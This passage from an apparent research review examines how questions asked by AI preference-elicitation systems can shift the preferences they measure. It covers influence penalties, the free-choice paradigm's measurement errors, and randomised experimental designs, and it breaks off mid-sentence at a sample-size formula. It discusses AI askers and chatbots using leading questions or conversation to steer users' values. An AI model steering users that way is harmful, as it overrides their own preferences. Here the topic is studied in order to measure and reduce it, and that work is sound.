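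But this measure doesn't penalize a preference change that doesn't affect what the person ends up with, even if she would resent the attempt. It also has the flaw that Carroll and colleagues found in serving a person's initial preferences, since it treats the earlier self as right. It would penalize Diana's trainer for a nudge that Diana is glad of an hour later.

The averaged distance seems the best default for an asker choosing between a few kinds of preference, because it works for both weights and categories and does not require deciding whose standards apply. The loss measure is more useful when the questions are followed by a single decision with known stakes.

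### What researchers have published

No published criterion appears to subtract a question's estimated influence on the answerer from the information the question gives, though several subtract or discount for other factors.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that scores a question by how much the answer should improve what it does next, minus the burden on the user of reading and answering it. In a household planning test with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. The users' intentions stayed fixed throughout the test.

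*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) multiplies a question's expected information gain by the probability that the respondent will answer it. This steers a survey away from long lists of options that people skip. The paper's first assumption is that preferences do not vary with time. The same kind of discount would do little to penalise questions that change preferences. Multiplying the leading question's 0.660 bits by its 85% chance of leaving the preference unchanged still gives 0.561, twice the neutral question's score.

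Gautheron and colleagues add a general utility term to information gain. The term can reward outcomes the researcher wants or penalise tasks that take too long. A designer could include influence in that term, but they do not suggest doing so.

The nearest working system is *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026), a language-model interviewer that scores a series of questions by

$$U = \alpha C - \beta L + \gamma E$$

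$C$ measures how well the answers cover the planned topics, $E$ measures how well they cover relevant topics that the interviewee brings up, and $L$ measures the burden of answering. Every few turns, the system simulates several ways the conversation could continue and recommends the one with the highest expected score. The paper notes that a designer could add ethical constraints as further terms, and an influence penalty would be one such term.

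Anugraha and colleagues looked for leading questions after the interviews instead of adding such a term. They interviewed 70 people, half with SparkMe and half with a rival system called MimiTalk, then had another model rate the questions. It gave the lowest rating to two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's.

Five human experts, however, rated SparkMe lower than MimiTalk on how well its questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions. Across ten transcripts from each system, SparkMe averaged 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20. The experts also commented that SparkMe's questions were sometimes long and heavily framed. With so few transcripts, the difference could be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect from a score that rewards content and has no term for framing.

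Other researchers treat influence as a tool. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot picks comparisons partly to direct a person's attention to certain features, so that her answers reveal more about the features the robot is unsure of. For *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the researchers voted on which wording would best lead people to judge paths the way a learning algorithm assumes. Both papers aim to make answers easier to interpret, and neither penalizes the effect on the person.

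*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own lives, measures both sides of the trade-off but scores them separately. Models averaged 24.2% for asking clarifying questions and 42.1% for avoiding manipulating users' values. Anthropic's models supported users best overall but came last on avoiding manipulation, with 25.1%. To combine the two scores into one, an evaluator would have to decide how much a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

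### Setting the exchange rate

Bits and influence are different kinds of quantity, so subtracting one from the other needs a justification. Gautheron and colleagues offer one for their own utility term. They argue that any reward can be written as the logarithm of a probability distribution over outcomes, with preferred outcomes more probable, which puts it in the same units as information. This is valid, but it doesn't determine how much influence should offset one bit of information. Doubling a penalty makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so choosing λ amounts to choosing how peaked to make it.

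Measuring influence in bits does not determine the rate λ either. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of 65/35 from 50/50 is 0.066 bits. If λ is 1, so that one bit of influence cancels one bit of information, the leading question scores 0.594 and easily beats the neutral one. The neutral question wins only if λ is above 5.8, and measuring both quantities in bits is no reason to choose a value that high over 1.

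A better reply is to measure both information and influence by their effect on the recommendation the person ends up with. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, 2024) scores a question by how much its answer should improve the final recommendation. In the messaging example, we can call a recommendation right if the app suits the preference the person had before the question. A guess is right 50% of the time, and a recommendation based on the neutral question is right 80% of the time. A recommendation based on the leading question is right 81.5% of the time, averaging 95% for people who already put privacy first and 68% for people who put convenience first.

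The leading question therefore improves accuracy by 1.5 percentage points but has a 15% chance of changing the person's preference. The neutral question is better if changing her preference is more than a tenth as bad as recommending the wrong app. If we judge recommendations by the post-question preference instead, the leading question is right 95% of the time, and the neutral question is better only if changing her preference is worse than a wrong recommendation. Comparisons like these are easier to debate than how many bits a change of preference is worth, since few people have an opinion on that.

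The designer can also think about the rate in terms of extra neutral questions. Four neutral questions with independent errors give 0.691 bits, more than the leading question's 0.660. The designer can ask whether saving someone three questions justifies a 15% chance of changing what that person wants. For a messaging app, it hardly could. In practice, matching the leading question would take somewhat more than four neutral questions, because a person who misreads one may misread the next in the same way.

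Most of these methods leave the designer to set the rate. Gautheron and colleagues let the researcher choose the stopping threshold, and researchers can also adjust SparkMe's weights. Bıyık and colleagues tune a constant in one of their cost functions on 100 simulated users. For each user, they find the value at which the next question stops being worthwhile just as learning levels off, and they average these values. This is a sensible way to save time, but it would be a poor way to set the rate for influence, because it depends on how fast the robot learns and not on what the person minds.

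A company that sells the private app has a reason to set λ low, so the answerer should have some say. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user configure the costs in REVOIR. *Vision* (2026) describes future assistants that act without waiting for a request and let people set an asking budget, postpone questions or name situations in which the assistant should not interrupt. People could similarly set a limit on influence, preferably before the subject comes up. Most would accept the default, though, so the company's choice would still matter a great deal.

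### Questions whose influence the asker underestimates

Estimates of influence contain errors, and picking the question with the best score favours questions whose influence has been underestimated. Suppose an asker compares ten questions that give the same information and have the same true influence, 0.15. Its estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten estimates will average 0.073, so the chosen question will typically look about half as influential as it is. With 100 candidates, the lowest estimate will average 0.025. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It is a particular danger for an asker built on a language model, because the model can write a hundred candidates in moments.

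An asker that assumes fixed preferences can also overestimate how much information a question gains. It credits the leading question with 0.714 bits when the true figure is 0.660, so a question that changes people's preferences may get too much credit for information as well as too small a penalty for influence.

The designer can base the penalty on the upper end of the plausible range for a question's influence. A question whose influence is poorly known then has to provide more information to get the top score. Estimating the top-scoring question's influence again with fresh data also helps, because errors in the new estimate played no part in its selection.

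Some influence comes from how the asker chooses questions rather than from any single question. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) warns that participants may notice an experiment adapting to them and behave differently. For example, someone who realises that every question follows up on her remarks about privacy may conclude that she ought to care about privacy. Estimating the influence of each question in isolation would miss this effect.

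### Subjects on which people have no settled view

A question is likely to influence people most on subjects where they have not yet made up their minds, so a penalty on influence steers the asker away from those subjects, of which there may be many. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant. For example, they choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than of 10% mortality, although the two mean the same.

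An asker that helps a patient choose a treatment might therefore ask about appointment times, on which she has firm views, and avoid asking about side effects, which she has never considered. This would keep its influence low but leave her unprepared for the most important part of the decision.

One remedy is to use the penalty only to choose how to raise a subject, not whether to raise it. The asker would first pick subjects by their importance to the decision. For each subject, it would then compare fair wordings, as with the explanations of lug depth, and penalise those that move people away from the average result. When asking about the treatment, it could give both the survival and mortality figures. This remedy does not protect against the effect of raising the subject at all, so it suits decisions that the person has to make anyway.

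The asker also needs a way to record that someone has no preference. *Vision* suggests that a future assistant might learn that a person has no single stable preference. If $\theta$ can take the value "no opinion", then learning that someone has no view counts as information, and the asker can collect it without pressing her to form one.

### Preferences that change partway through

Whichever score an asker uses, earlier answers can mislead it once the person's preference has changed. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulations to find out how much this matters in active learning, where the asker chooses each question based on the answers so far.

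The researchers simulated people who compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney, and chose the one with the higher weighted total of its features. Each person's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some people kept only the most important feature, and others kept only a random one. Others went from using one feature to using all of them, or switched to an unrelated set of weights. The researchers tested random questions against two active methods, one of which picked the comparison with the highest expected information gain.

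Before preferences changed, both active methods predicted people's choices better than random questions did. Whether they regained that lead afterwards depended on how complex the preferences were. With five features, when only the weight of the most important one changed after ten comparisons, the information-gain method beat random questions again within about ten more. When all the weights were replaced, it took up to 20. With ten features and a later change, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, for the rest of the 50 comparisons.

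The experimenters fixed the timing of these changes in advance, so the questions did not cause them. The simulations therefore cannot show how much questions influence preferences, or whether a penalty would reduce that influence. They do suggest a practical reason to care about it, since an asker that changes someone's preference early may waste many of its later questions.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight. This is good advice for an asker that wants to know people's current preferences. But after a leading question, the recent answers come from people whose preferences the question may have changed. An asker that relied on those answers would learn the effects of its own influence more quickly and discard its evidence of what people wanted before.

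Deciding which preference to learn is hard even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied about 400 people who compared hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions. When people saw the same pair again, they changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. Everyone answered at least 180 comparisons, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the earlier sessions, so it cannot show whether the questions themselves changed anyone's preferences.

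According to the paper, the cause of a preference change determines whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither, since a change that comes from reflection deserves respect but one that comes from tiredness does not. A choice between two patients does not, on its own, reveal the cause.

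## Separating what an answer reveals from what the question changed

An influence penalty needs an estimate of how much each question changes people's preferences. The obvious estimate, the difference between how much people say they like something before and after the question, can be nonzero even when nobody's preferences have changed. Psychologists used this method to study the effects of choosing for about fifty years before two researchers showed that it had this problem.

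### Rating, choosing and rating again

The method, which psychologists call the free-choice paradigm, began with Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). Students at the University of Minnesota rated eight products, such as a toaster and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Each student then chose one of two products to take home as payment. Brehm had picked two that the student had rated either close together or further apart, though the student believed the pair was random. After choosing, the students rated all eight products again. Many later versions offer two items with the same first rating.

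Brehm found that the gap between students' ratings of the chosen and rejected products usually widened, which psychologists call spreading. It widened by 0.92 points for close pairs and 0.62 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who also read reports on the two products, it widened by 0.79 points for close pairs and 0.11 for the others, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Students who received a product as a gift, without choosing, did not come to like it more.

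Psychologists usually explain spreading with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and people ease the discomfort by deciding they like the chosen item more and the rejected one less. The theory predicts the most change after close choices, because the rejected item is then nearly as attractive as the chosen one. Dozens of experiments found spreading, and psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

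### Why ratings spread when nobody changes

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that spreading is weak evidence of change. They start from three premises that almost every model of choice accepts:

1. Ratings follow preferences on average.
2. Any single rating contains some noise, because people hurry or are unsure how to use the scale.
3. Choices follow preferences at least some of the time.

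Someone who gives two items the same rating may still like one of them better, because ratings are noisy. If so, she will probably choose that item when asked to pick between them. When she rates both again, the noise will be different, and the item she chose will tend to get the higher rating. A researcher who sees this gap may conclude that choosing changed her preference, when the choice may only have revealed a preference she already had.

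An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A person's true liking for each messaging app is either 6 or 8 out of 10, with even odds, and never changes. Each rating she gives is one point too high or one point too low, also with even odds. When she chooses between two apps, she picks the one she likes better 90% of the time, or picks at random if she likes them equally.

Someone rates two apps 7 each, chooses one, and then rates both again. Because her ratings contain error, her true liking for each app is equally likely to be 6 or 8, so there is a 50% chance that she likes one better. If she does, her true liking averages 7.8 for the app she chooses and 6.2 for the one she rejects. If she likes them equally, both average 7. Overall, the chosen app averages 7.4 and the rejected one 6.6, so we should expect her second ratings to differ by 0.8 points even though her preferences haven't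 changed.

The same mistake can occur with a series of choices and no second rating, which is closer to how an asker works. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third. They picked the rejected one only 37% of the time, which looked like evidence that rejecting it had made them like it less. But if all orders of preference were equally likely at the start, we should expect them to pick it only a third of the time even if no child changed her mind. A child who prefers A to B must have one of three orders (ABC, ACB or CAB), and B beats C only in the first.

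Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated a free-choice experiment. Their artificial participants each had a fixed true liking for 80 items, rated them with random noise, chose between items with equal ratings and rated everything again. Over 10,000 repetitions, the chosen items ended with higher ratings than the rejected ones. Choices between items first rated more than two points apart produced no noticeable further spread in ratings. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so a larger effect for close choices cannot by itself show that dissonance caused it.

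A related problem is that Brehm left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower, after checking that this could not explain his main result. Their ratings, if anything, had also moved towards their choices. This movement also follows from Chen and Risen's premises, because someone who chooses the product she rated lower has given evidence that her rating was wrong.

Researchers still measure preference change by subtraction. In *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025), people chose between two jobs, and the researchers subtracted their preference scores before the experiment from their scores after it. The average shift was 25.6 points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. Without a correction, nobody can tell how much of such a shift comes from noise in the first scores.

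### When the error changes direction

Chen and Risen also offered a proof that stable preferences always produce positive spreading, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is wrong. It assumes that a gap between two first ratings will, on average, be just as wide in the second ratings. But a wide gap is often partly due to chance, so it tends to shrink in the second ratings (regression to the mean). Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that false spreading is always positive when the first ratings are equal, and gave an example in which it is negative when they are two points apart.

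The same is true of the invented example. The table also gives the expected information gain from asking which of the two apps she prefers.

| First ratings of the two apps | Information gained from the choice | Average apparent shift towards the chosen app |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 0.27 bits | +0.8 points |
| 9 and 7 | 0.15 bits | 0 |
| 9 and 5 | 0 bits | −1.6 points |

In the last row, a rating of 9 can only be a true 8 rated too high, and a 5 can only be a true 6 rated too low, so the true gap is 2 points. The gap between the second ratings shrinks towards 2, which looks like a shift away from the app she usually chooses. Her choice gives no information because the ratings already show which app she prefers.

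Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the older experiments still provide some evidence that choosing changes preferences. They argue that if noise alone explained the results, researchers should often have found negative spreading, yet the published results are consistently positive. This argument has limited force, because most of the experiments used close pairs, for which noise alone gives a positive result. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also acknowledge that experiments with negative results may have gone unpublished.

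### Designs that remove the error

Chen and Risen's own remedy was to give a comparison group the same tasks in a different order. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had placed seventh and ninth in the first ranking. Half chose before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it.

Students who chose between the two rankings showed a spread of 2.20 places, and those who chose after both showed 1.75, a difference well within chance. In that experiment, only one of each student's twelve choices would earn a poster. In a second experiment, 100 students each believed they would certainly receive the print they chose. The spreads were 1.94 for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06). About four-fifths of the apparent change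 in the first experiment, and half in the second, therefore appeared even when students had not yet chosen.

Another approach is to use a choice that cannot reflect a preference. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment in which people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen had shown meaningless strings of letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them.

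In a third design, the implicit choice paradigm, the researcher takes two items with equal ratings and pairs one with something better and the other with something worse, so people never choose between the two. Most people will reject the first and choose the second. The researcher has to keep everyone in the analysis, including those who choose unexpectedly, because excluding them would bring the error back.

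Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm*, proved that an experiment needs no comparison group if it fixes the pair of items in advance or draws it at random, instead of picking it from the person's own ratings. If preferences are stable, the first and second ratings are then interchangeable, so swapping them cannot change the expected value of the spread. Swapping them also reverses the spread's sign, so its expected value must be zero. An asker that adapts to the person picks each comparison based on her earlier answers, so its records of what people said before and after a question are especially likely to mislead.

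These designs deal with the noise in the first rating, but Selinger and Tapp point out that other explanations remain possible. A person may remember her choice and rate the items to match it. Or choosing may make her think harder about the two items, which makes her second rating more accurate without changing her preference. In one of their simulations, harder thinking alone produced a spread of 0.14 places in a design without a comparison group, but only 0.01 in Chen and Risen's design. A comparison group may therefore be worth the extra effort even where the mathematics does not require one.

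### How much change is left

Izuma and Murayama combined the four results then available from experiments that avoided the error and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of experiments with the error had found 0.61.

In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using corrected designs. They found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that publication bias explained it. This interval overlaps with the earlier meta-analysis's, so the two don't contradict each other. The later one is the better guide because it covers ten times as many studies.

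A more recent experiment, reported in Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Georg Granić's *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2023), tested whether merely choosing something makes people want it more and, unlike the meta-analyses, found no effect. They registered their plan in advance, randomised people's first choices between monetary lotteries and gave them a financial stake in their decisions. One possible reason for the different result is that people know a lottery's odds and prizes, which leaves less room for reinterpretation than a painting or a holiday. Another is that people answer more carefully when money depends on it. If the first reason is right, the meta-analyses are the better guide to questions about privacy or medical treatment, where the options are also open to reinterpretation.

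Even where the effect is real, dissonance may not be the cause. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had people rate snack foods before, during and after choosing between them. The ratings spread apart while people were deciding and moved partly back afterwards, which is hard to explain by discomfort about a decision already made. *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (2020) proposes that people facing a difficult choice refine their estimates of how much they value the options.

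Evidence for dissonance theory has also been questioned in the induced-compliance paradigm, in which people act against their beliefs, for instance by writing an essay for a position they oppose. The theory predicts that their attitudes will change more if they felt free to refuse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, researchers in 39 laboratories tested this on nearly 4,900 people. Their report, *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, concludes that the results call into question whether the paradigm provides robust evidence for the theory. This does not undermine the 43 free-choice studies, but it weakens the case for using dissonance theory to predict which questions will change people most.

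A designer might not count a preference change against a question if it comes from people working out what they already wanted, but would have reason to count it if it comes from people justifying a choice they made almost at random. Experiments that measure spreading, the widening gap between people's ratings of chosen and rejected options after a choice, cannot separate these two causes.

### Close comparisons

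Suppose a designer ignores this and sets each question's influence penalty from before-and-after ratings. In the example with two apps, no question has any influence. Yet comparing the apps rated 7 and 7 appears to shift her by 0.8 points, while comparing those rated 9 and 7 appears to shift her by nothing. At any exchange rate above 0.15 bits per point, the asker would reject the more informative question because of influence it does not have. If the designer also let negative estimates count, the comparison between 9 and 5 would receive a bonus despite giving no information.

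This error tends to arise in close comparisons, which askers also tend to choose. If people answered without mistakes, a comparison between two options would be most informative when the asker considered both answers equally likely. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), which assumes error-free answers and a single true set of preferences, describes an established approach of choosing questions for "choice balance". Real preference change also seems to be greatest in close comparisons. According to *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, spreading is particularly high when choices are difficult, for example because the options are close in value. It therefore seems likely that an asker seeking information will often pick the questions that change people's preferences most.

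That last step is an inference, and it is weaker than it looks because a comparison can be close in two senses. The asker may be unable to predict the answer, or the person may be unable to decide. Expected information gain is already low when the person is torn, as with the robot's choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. If the asker considers either preference equally likely, a question that the person would answer correctly only 60% of the time gives 0.029 bits. Dissonance and refinement are both supposed to act on people who are torn, so an asker that models noise correctly will avoid many of the riskiest comparisons even without a penalty for preference change.

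The protection fails if the asker assumes that people answer every question equally reliably, because it then cannot tell a choice the person finds hard from one that is only hard to predict. The problem probably grows during the dialogue. Once the asker has learned the person's clear preferences, most of the comparisons it still cannot predict will be those she finds hard herself. A designer could reduce the risk by letting her answer "about the same".

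Nobody knows how large the effect is in an actual elicitation dialogue. People in free-choice experiments usually choose between things they expect to receive, whereas an asker's questions are often hypothetical. Chen and Risen found a smaller difference between their groups when a choice was unlikely to earn a poster, which may mean that hypothetical questions have less influence, but neither that difference nor the larger one was statistically reliable. None of the experimenters calculated how much information the choices gave. There is good evidence that close choices tend to produce both more spreading and more false spreading, but nobody has shown that the questions with the highest information scores have the most influence.

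A designer also can't rely on estimates of influence for individual people. Izuma and Murayama calculated from one brain-imaging experiment's data that the standard before-and-after measure explained only about 28% of the variation between people in how much their preferences actually changed. An asker that used this measure to identify impressionable users would often pick the wrong people.

Changing the type of question doesn't help either. If someone says that privacy matters little and then chooses the private app, the first question may have changed her preference, or the two questions may have different kinds of noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) allows for such differences when it compares people's choices with the values they put on the same options. A fair test has to do this, but earlier research often read disagreement between choices and valuations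 as a sign that people have no stable preferences.

A leading question pushes most people in the same direction, whereas choice-induced change moves each person towards whichever answer she gave to a balanced comparison. Opposite shifts cancel in a group average, so an experiment that compared only averages could miss this kind of change.

A question that changes someone's preference could also mislead the asker. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two apps picks the more private one, comes to like it a little more because she picked it, and gives the same answer when asked again. The asker takes her consistency as evidence that the first answer was reliable, even though the question produced some of it.

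## Measuring the influence of questions by experiment

The most direct way to measure a question's influence on people is to choose at random who is asked it. Random assignment makes those who are asked and those who are not alike on average beforehand, so the noise that produces false spreading in free-choice experiments affects both groups equally. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is the question's average influence compared with whatever the second group experienced. Researchers have made such comparisons for decades with health questionnaires, and more recently with language models, but most of these studies randomised something much bigger than one question.

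### Questions that change what people do

Asking people about a behaviour can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%.

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests that compared the later behaviour of people who had stated an intention or predicted their own behaviour with that of people who hadn't. The average effect was d = 0.24, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If half of a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect of that size means that about 61% would do it after being asked about it.

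*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found a much smaller effect, d = 0.06, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 53%.

| Group of tests | Wood and colleagues | Miles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Health behaviour only | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Students | 0.31 | 0.14 |
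| Non-students | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Behaviour measured objectively | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Behaviour that people reported themselves | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The narrower subject of the second review doesn't explain the gap, since the first review found a larger average effect for health behaviour than for behaviour overall. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, offer several other reasons, though they are not neutral, having worked on an earlier version of the review with the smaller effect. They note that Wood and colleagues included experiments without random assignment, and that the two teams sorted behaviours differently. One review counted blood donation as health behaviour, while the other counted it as helping others. When the commentators applied the other team's categories to their own trials,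 their estimate for health rose from 0.09 to 0.14, which closed about a quarter of the gap.

About two-thirds of the tests in the larger review used students, who showed bigger effects in both reviews. Tests in laboratories found an average effect of 0.38, compared with 0.17 elsewhere.

Unpublished results probably affect the average as well. Researchers often test a question inside a larger study, and may not mention the test if they found no effect. Wood and colleagues estimated that 18 tests were missing and that including them would lower the average to 0.15. In the review by Miles and colleagues, the six preregistered trials averaged −0.02 (indistinguishable from zero), while the other 37 averaged 0.09.

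That is a good reason for doubt, but the six registered trials are not a clean test. Two of them, which together had three-quarters of the participants, also asked participants about regret they might feel later. Wood and colleagues had already found a smaller effect in studies with such questions (0.08, against 0.26 in the rest). For adults outside a laboratory, 0.06 still seems the safer guess for an average question. The effect of any particular question could be very different. Two small trials on flossing averaged 0.50, while the trials on sexual behaviour found no clear effect.

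Most of these trials compare a whole questionnaire with no questionnaire, so they cannot show which question had an effect, or whether a question was necessary. A questionnaire about vaccination also reminds people that vaccines exist. Rodrigues and colleagues argue that public health needs a comparison between questionnaires and simple reminders. An asker's designer needs this comparison too, because mentioning privacy in a statement might influence people as much as asking about it. Some trials do vary the questions. For example, an eight-arm trial on flu vaccination varied which beliefs the questionnaire covered, but Miles and colleagues merged arms to include the trial in their average.

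Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute for comparing questions within one randomized experiment. Studies that asked people to predict their behaviour found an average effect of 0.29, and those that asked about intentions found 0.12, but this difference could be due to chance. The studies also differed in their topics, participants and accompanying questions, none of which were assigned at random.

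A change in behaviour may not reflect a change in preference. One explanation of the effect is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, so people act on it more. For example, someone who always meant to floss may do so after a survey without any change in what she wants. Wood and colleagues found slight support for this explanation and none for cognitive dissonance, but they had to rate attitudes and discomfort from the descriptions of the studies. The reviews are therefore stronger evidence that questions can change behaviour than that they change preferences.

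### People questioned by GPT-4

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) checked more directly for a change in preference in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Their method, GATE, has a language model question a person and then predict that person's judgments. GPT-4 spent five minutes asking people which articles they liked, when it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looked like. Other participants instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples. All 388 people then gave yes-or-no judgments on test items.

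To see whether the questioning had influenced anyone, Li and colleagues compared the share of "yes" answers to each test item among people GPT-4 had questioned with the share among people who had written a paragraph. When they plotted one share against the other, the points lay close to the diagonal, where the shares are equal. They concluded that questioning by a language model does not shift preferences.

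The data support a narrower conclusion because the groups were small. On each subject, only 26 to 30 people wrote paragraphs, and GPT-4 questioned 58 to 92. For an item that half of people would accept, the shares accepting it in the two groups could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction by chance. Having many items makes it easier to detect a shift in the same direction across all of them, but less than it might seem, because the same few people answered every item. Li and colleagues judged the match from the plot and reported no statistical test alongside it.

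Even an experiment with thousands of participants would miss changes that cancel out, as when the questions turn some people against an item and win over an equal number of others. There is some reason to expect this, because a question that brings attitudes to mind pushes people with opposite attitudes in opposite directions. Wood and colleagues cite studies in which asking about a behavior made people with a negative attitude toward it less likely to do it.

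With ratings on a scale, an experimenter might notice such a change because the answers would spread out. This doesn't work for yes-or-no answers, because their spread depends only on the share of people who say yes.

Comparing against the baseline also misses any effect that writing and answering questions share, since writing about one's preferences for five minutes is itself a kind of reflection. Participants reported that GPT-4's questions brought up considerations they hadn't thought of, which is a plausible way for a preference to change. The check makes it unlikely that GPT-4 persuaded most people to approve of theft, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes or changes in opposite directions.

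### Conversations that shift priorities

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues did find a shift, of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations towards personal interests, when people discussed a dilemma with a chatbot instead of reading a fixed text. Its main measure compares how far each group moved:

$$\tau = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{chat}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{text}}$$

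One task later, the differences for the three chatbots ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points on the six-point scale, and none was statistically significant.

This is good evidence about conversations, but it cannot show which question, if any, caused the shift. Everyone who chatted clicked to send the same opening message, which asked what was worth weighing. The rest of the conversation was unscripted. The models raised considerations and commented on what people wrote, and each person typed replies and spent more time on the dilemma. Random assignment covered all of this together, so any part of it could have caused the shift.

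To measure whether a question changes people's preferences, an experimenter would have to decide at random whether the model asks it. Searching the transcripts afterwards could mislead, because a model might ask about career prospects mainly when someone has already brought them up. People who heard that question would then care more about careers than people who didn't, even if the question had no effect.

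Rahman and colleagues suggest keeping such temporary shifts out of a profile of someone's values by measuring those values before the conversation, separately from it, or again later.

### Clarifying questions and acceptance

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing individual questions. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each task had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a free choice. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the person could install it herself or hire someone. The assistant asked half of the participants about two of the three choices and based its recommendation on their answers. For the other half, it asked nothing and picked the options at random. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement.

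People who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% for those who had not, and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each one, compared with 81. They also accepted more of the faulty recommendations (52% against 39%). They pointed out the fault in 30% of these cases, compared with 38% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment shows a change in how people judged the assistant's advice. It did not measure whether their preferences changed, because nobody asked the second group which option they would have chosen. Requests for a different option fell from 19% of cases to 11%, but that could be because the recommendations suited people better.

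Comparing results among people who were all asked questions comes closer to measuring the effect of a single question. The experimenters rotated which two parts of each task the assistant asked about, so that every fault appeared equally often in a part it had asked about and in a part it hadn't. People accepted 72% of the faulty paragraphs in the parts it had asked about and 59% in the others. But the paragraphs in the parts it had asked about also followed the person's own choices, so either the question or the match with her choice could have made her less careful. To separate the two effects, the assistant could ask everyone the questions but replace half of the answers with randomly chosen options.

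The finding gives askers reason to be cautious about using acceptance as a measure of success. A person who has answered several questions may accept a recommendation because she feels understood, whether or not it fits what she wants.

### Randomising one question

Two simple designs can isolate a question's influence. The experimenter can randomise the wording, so that everyone is asked about the same subject at the same point but in one of two versions, or randomise whether the question is asked at all.

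The designs measure influence against different baselines. In the earlier messaging case, comparing the question that leads towards privacy with the neutral question would show an influence of 10 points, and comparing it with asking nothing would show 15. The second figure includes the effect of raising the subject, which matters more when the asker could have stayed quiet.

Leaving out a question also shortens the dialogue and moves the later questions earlier, and the order of questions can affect answers. An experimenter can fill the gap with a question on another subject. Wood and colleagues accepted comparison groups that answered no questions and groups that answered questions about a different behaviour, so their average mixes two baselines.

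With an adaptive asker, the answer to the tested question also affects which questions come next. If a person says that privacy matters and the asker follows up with three more questions about it, the measured influence of the first question includes the influence of the three follow-ups. This combined figure is the right one for deciding whether to start that line of questioning. To measure the influence of the first question alone, the experimenter has to fix the later questions in advance.

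Whichever design the researcher uses, she should compare everyone she assigned to each group, including people who skipped the question or quit. People who finish a set of questions about privacy may care more about privacy than those who quit, in which case leaving out the quitters would make the questions look influential even if they changed no one's preferences.

### How many people an experiment needs

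Small influences need large experiments. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is

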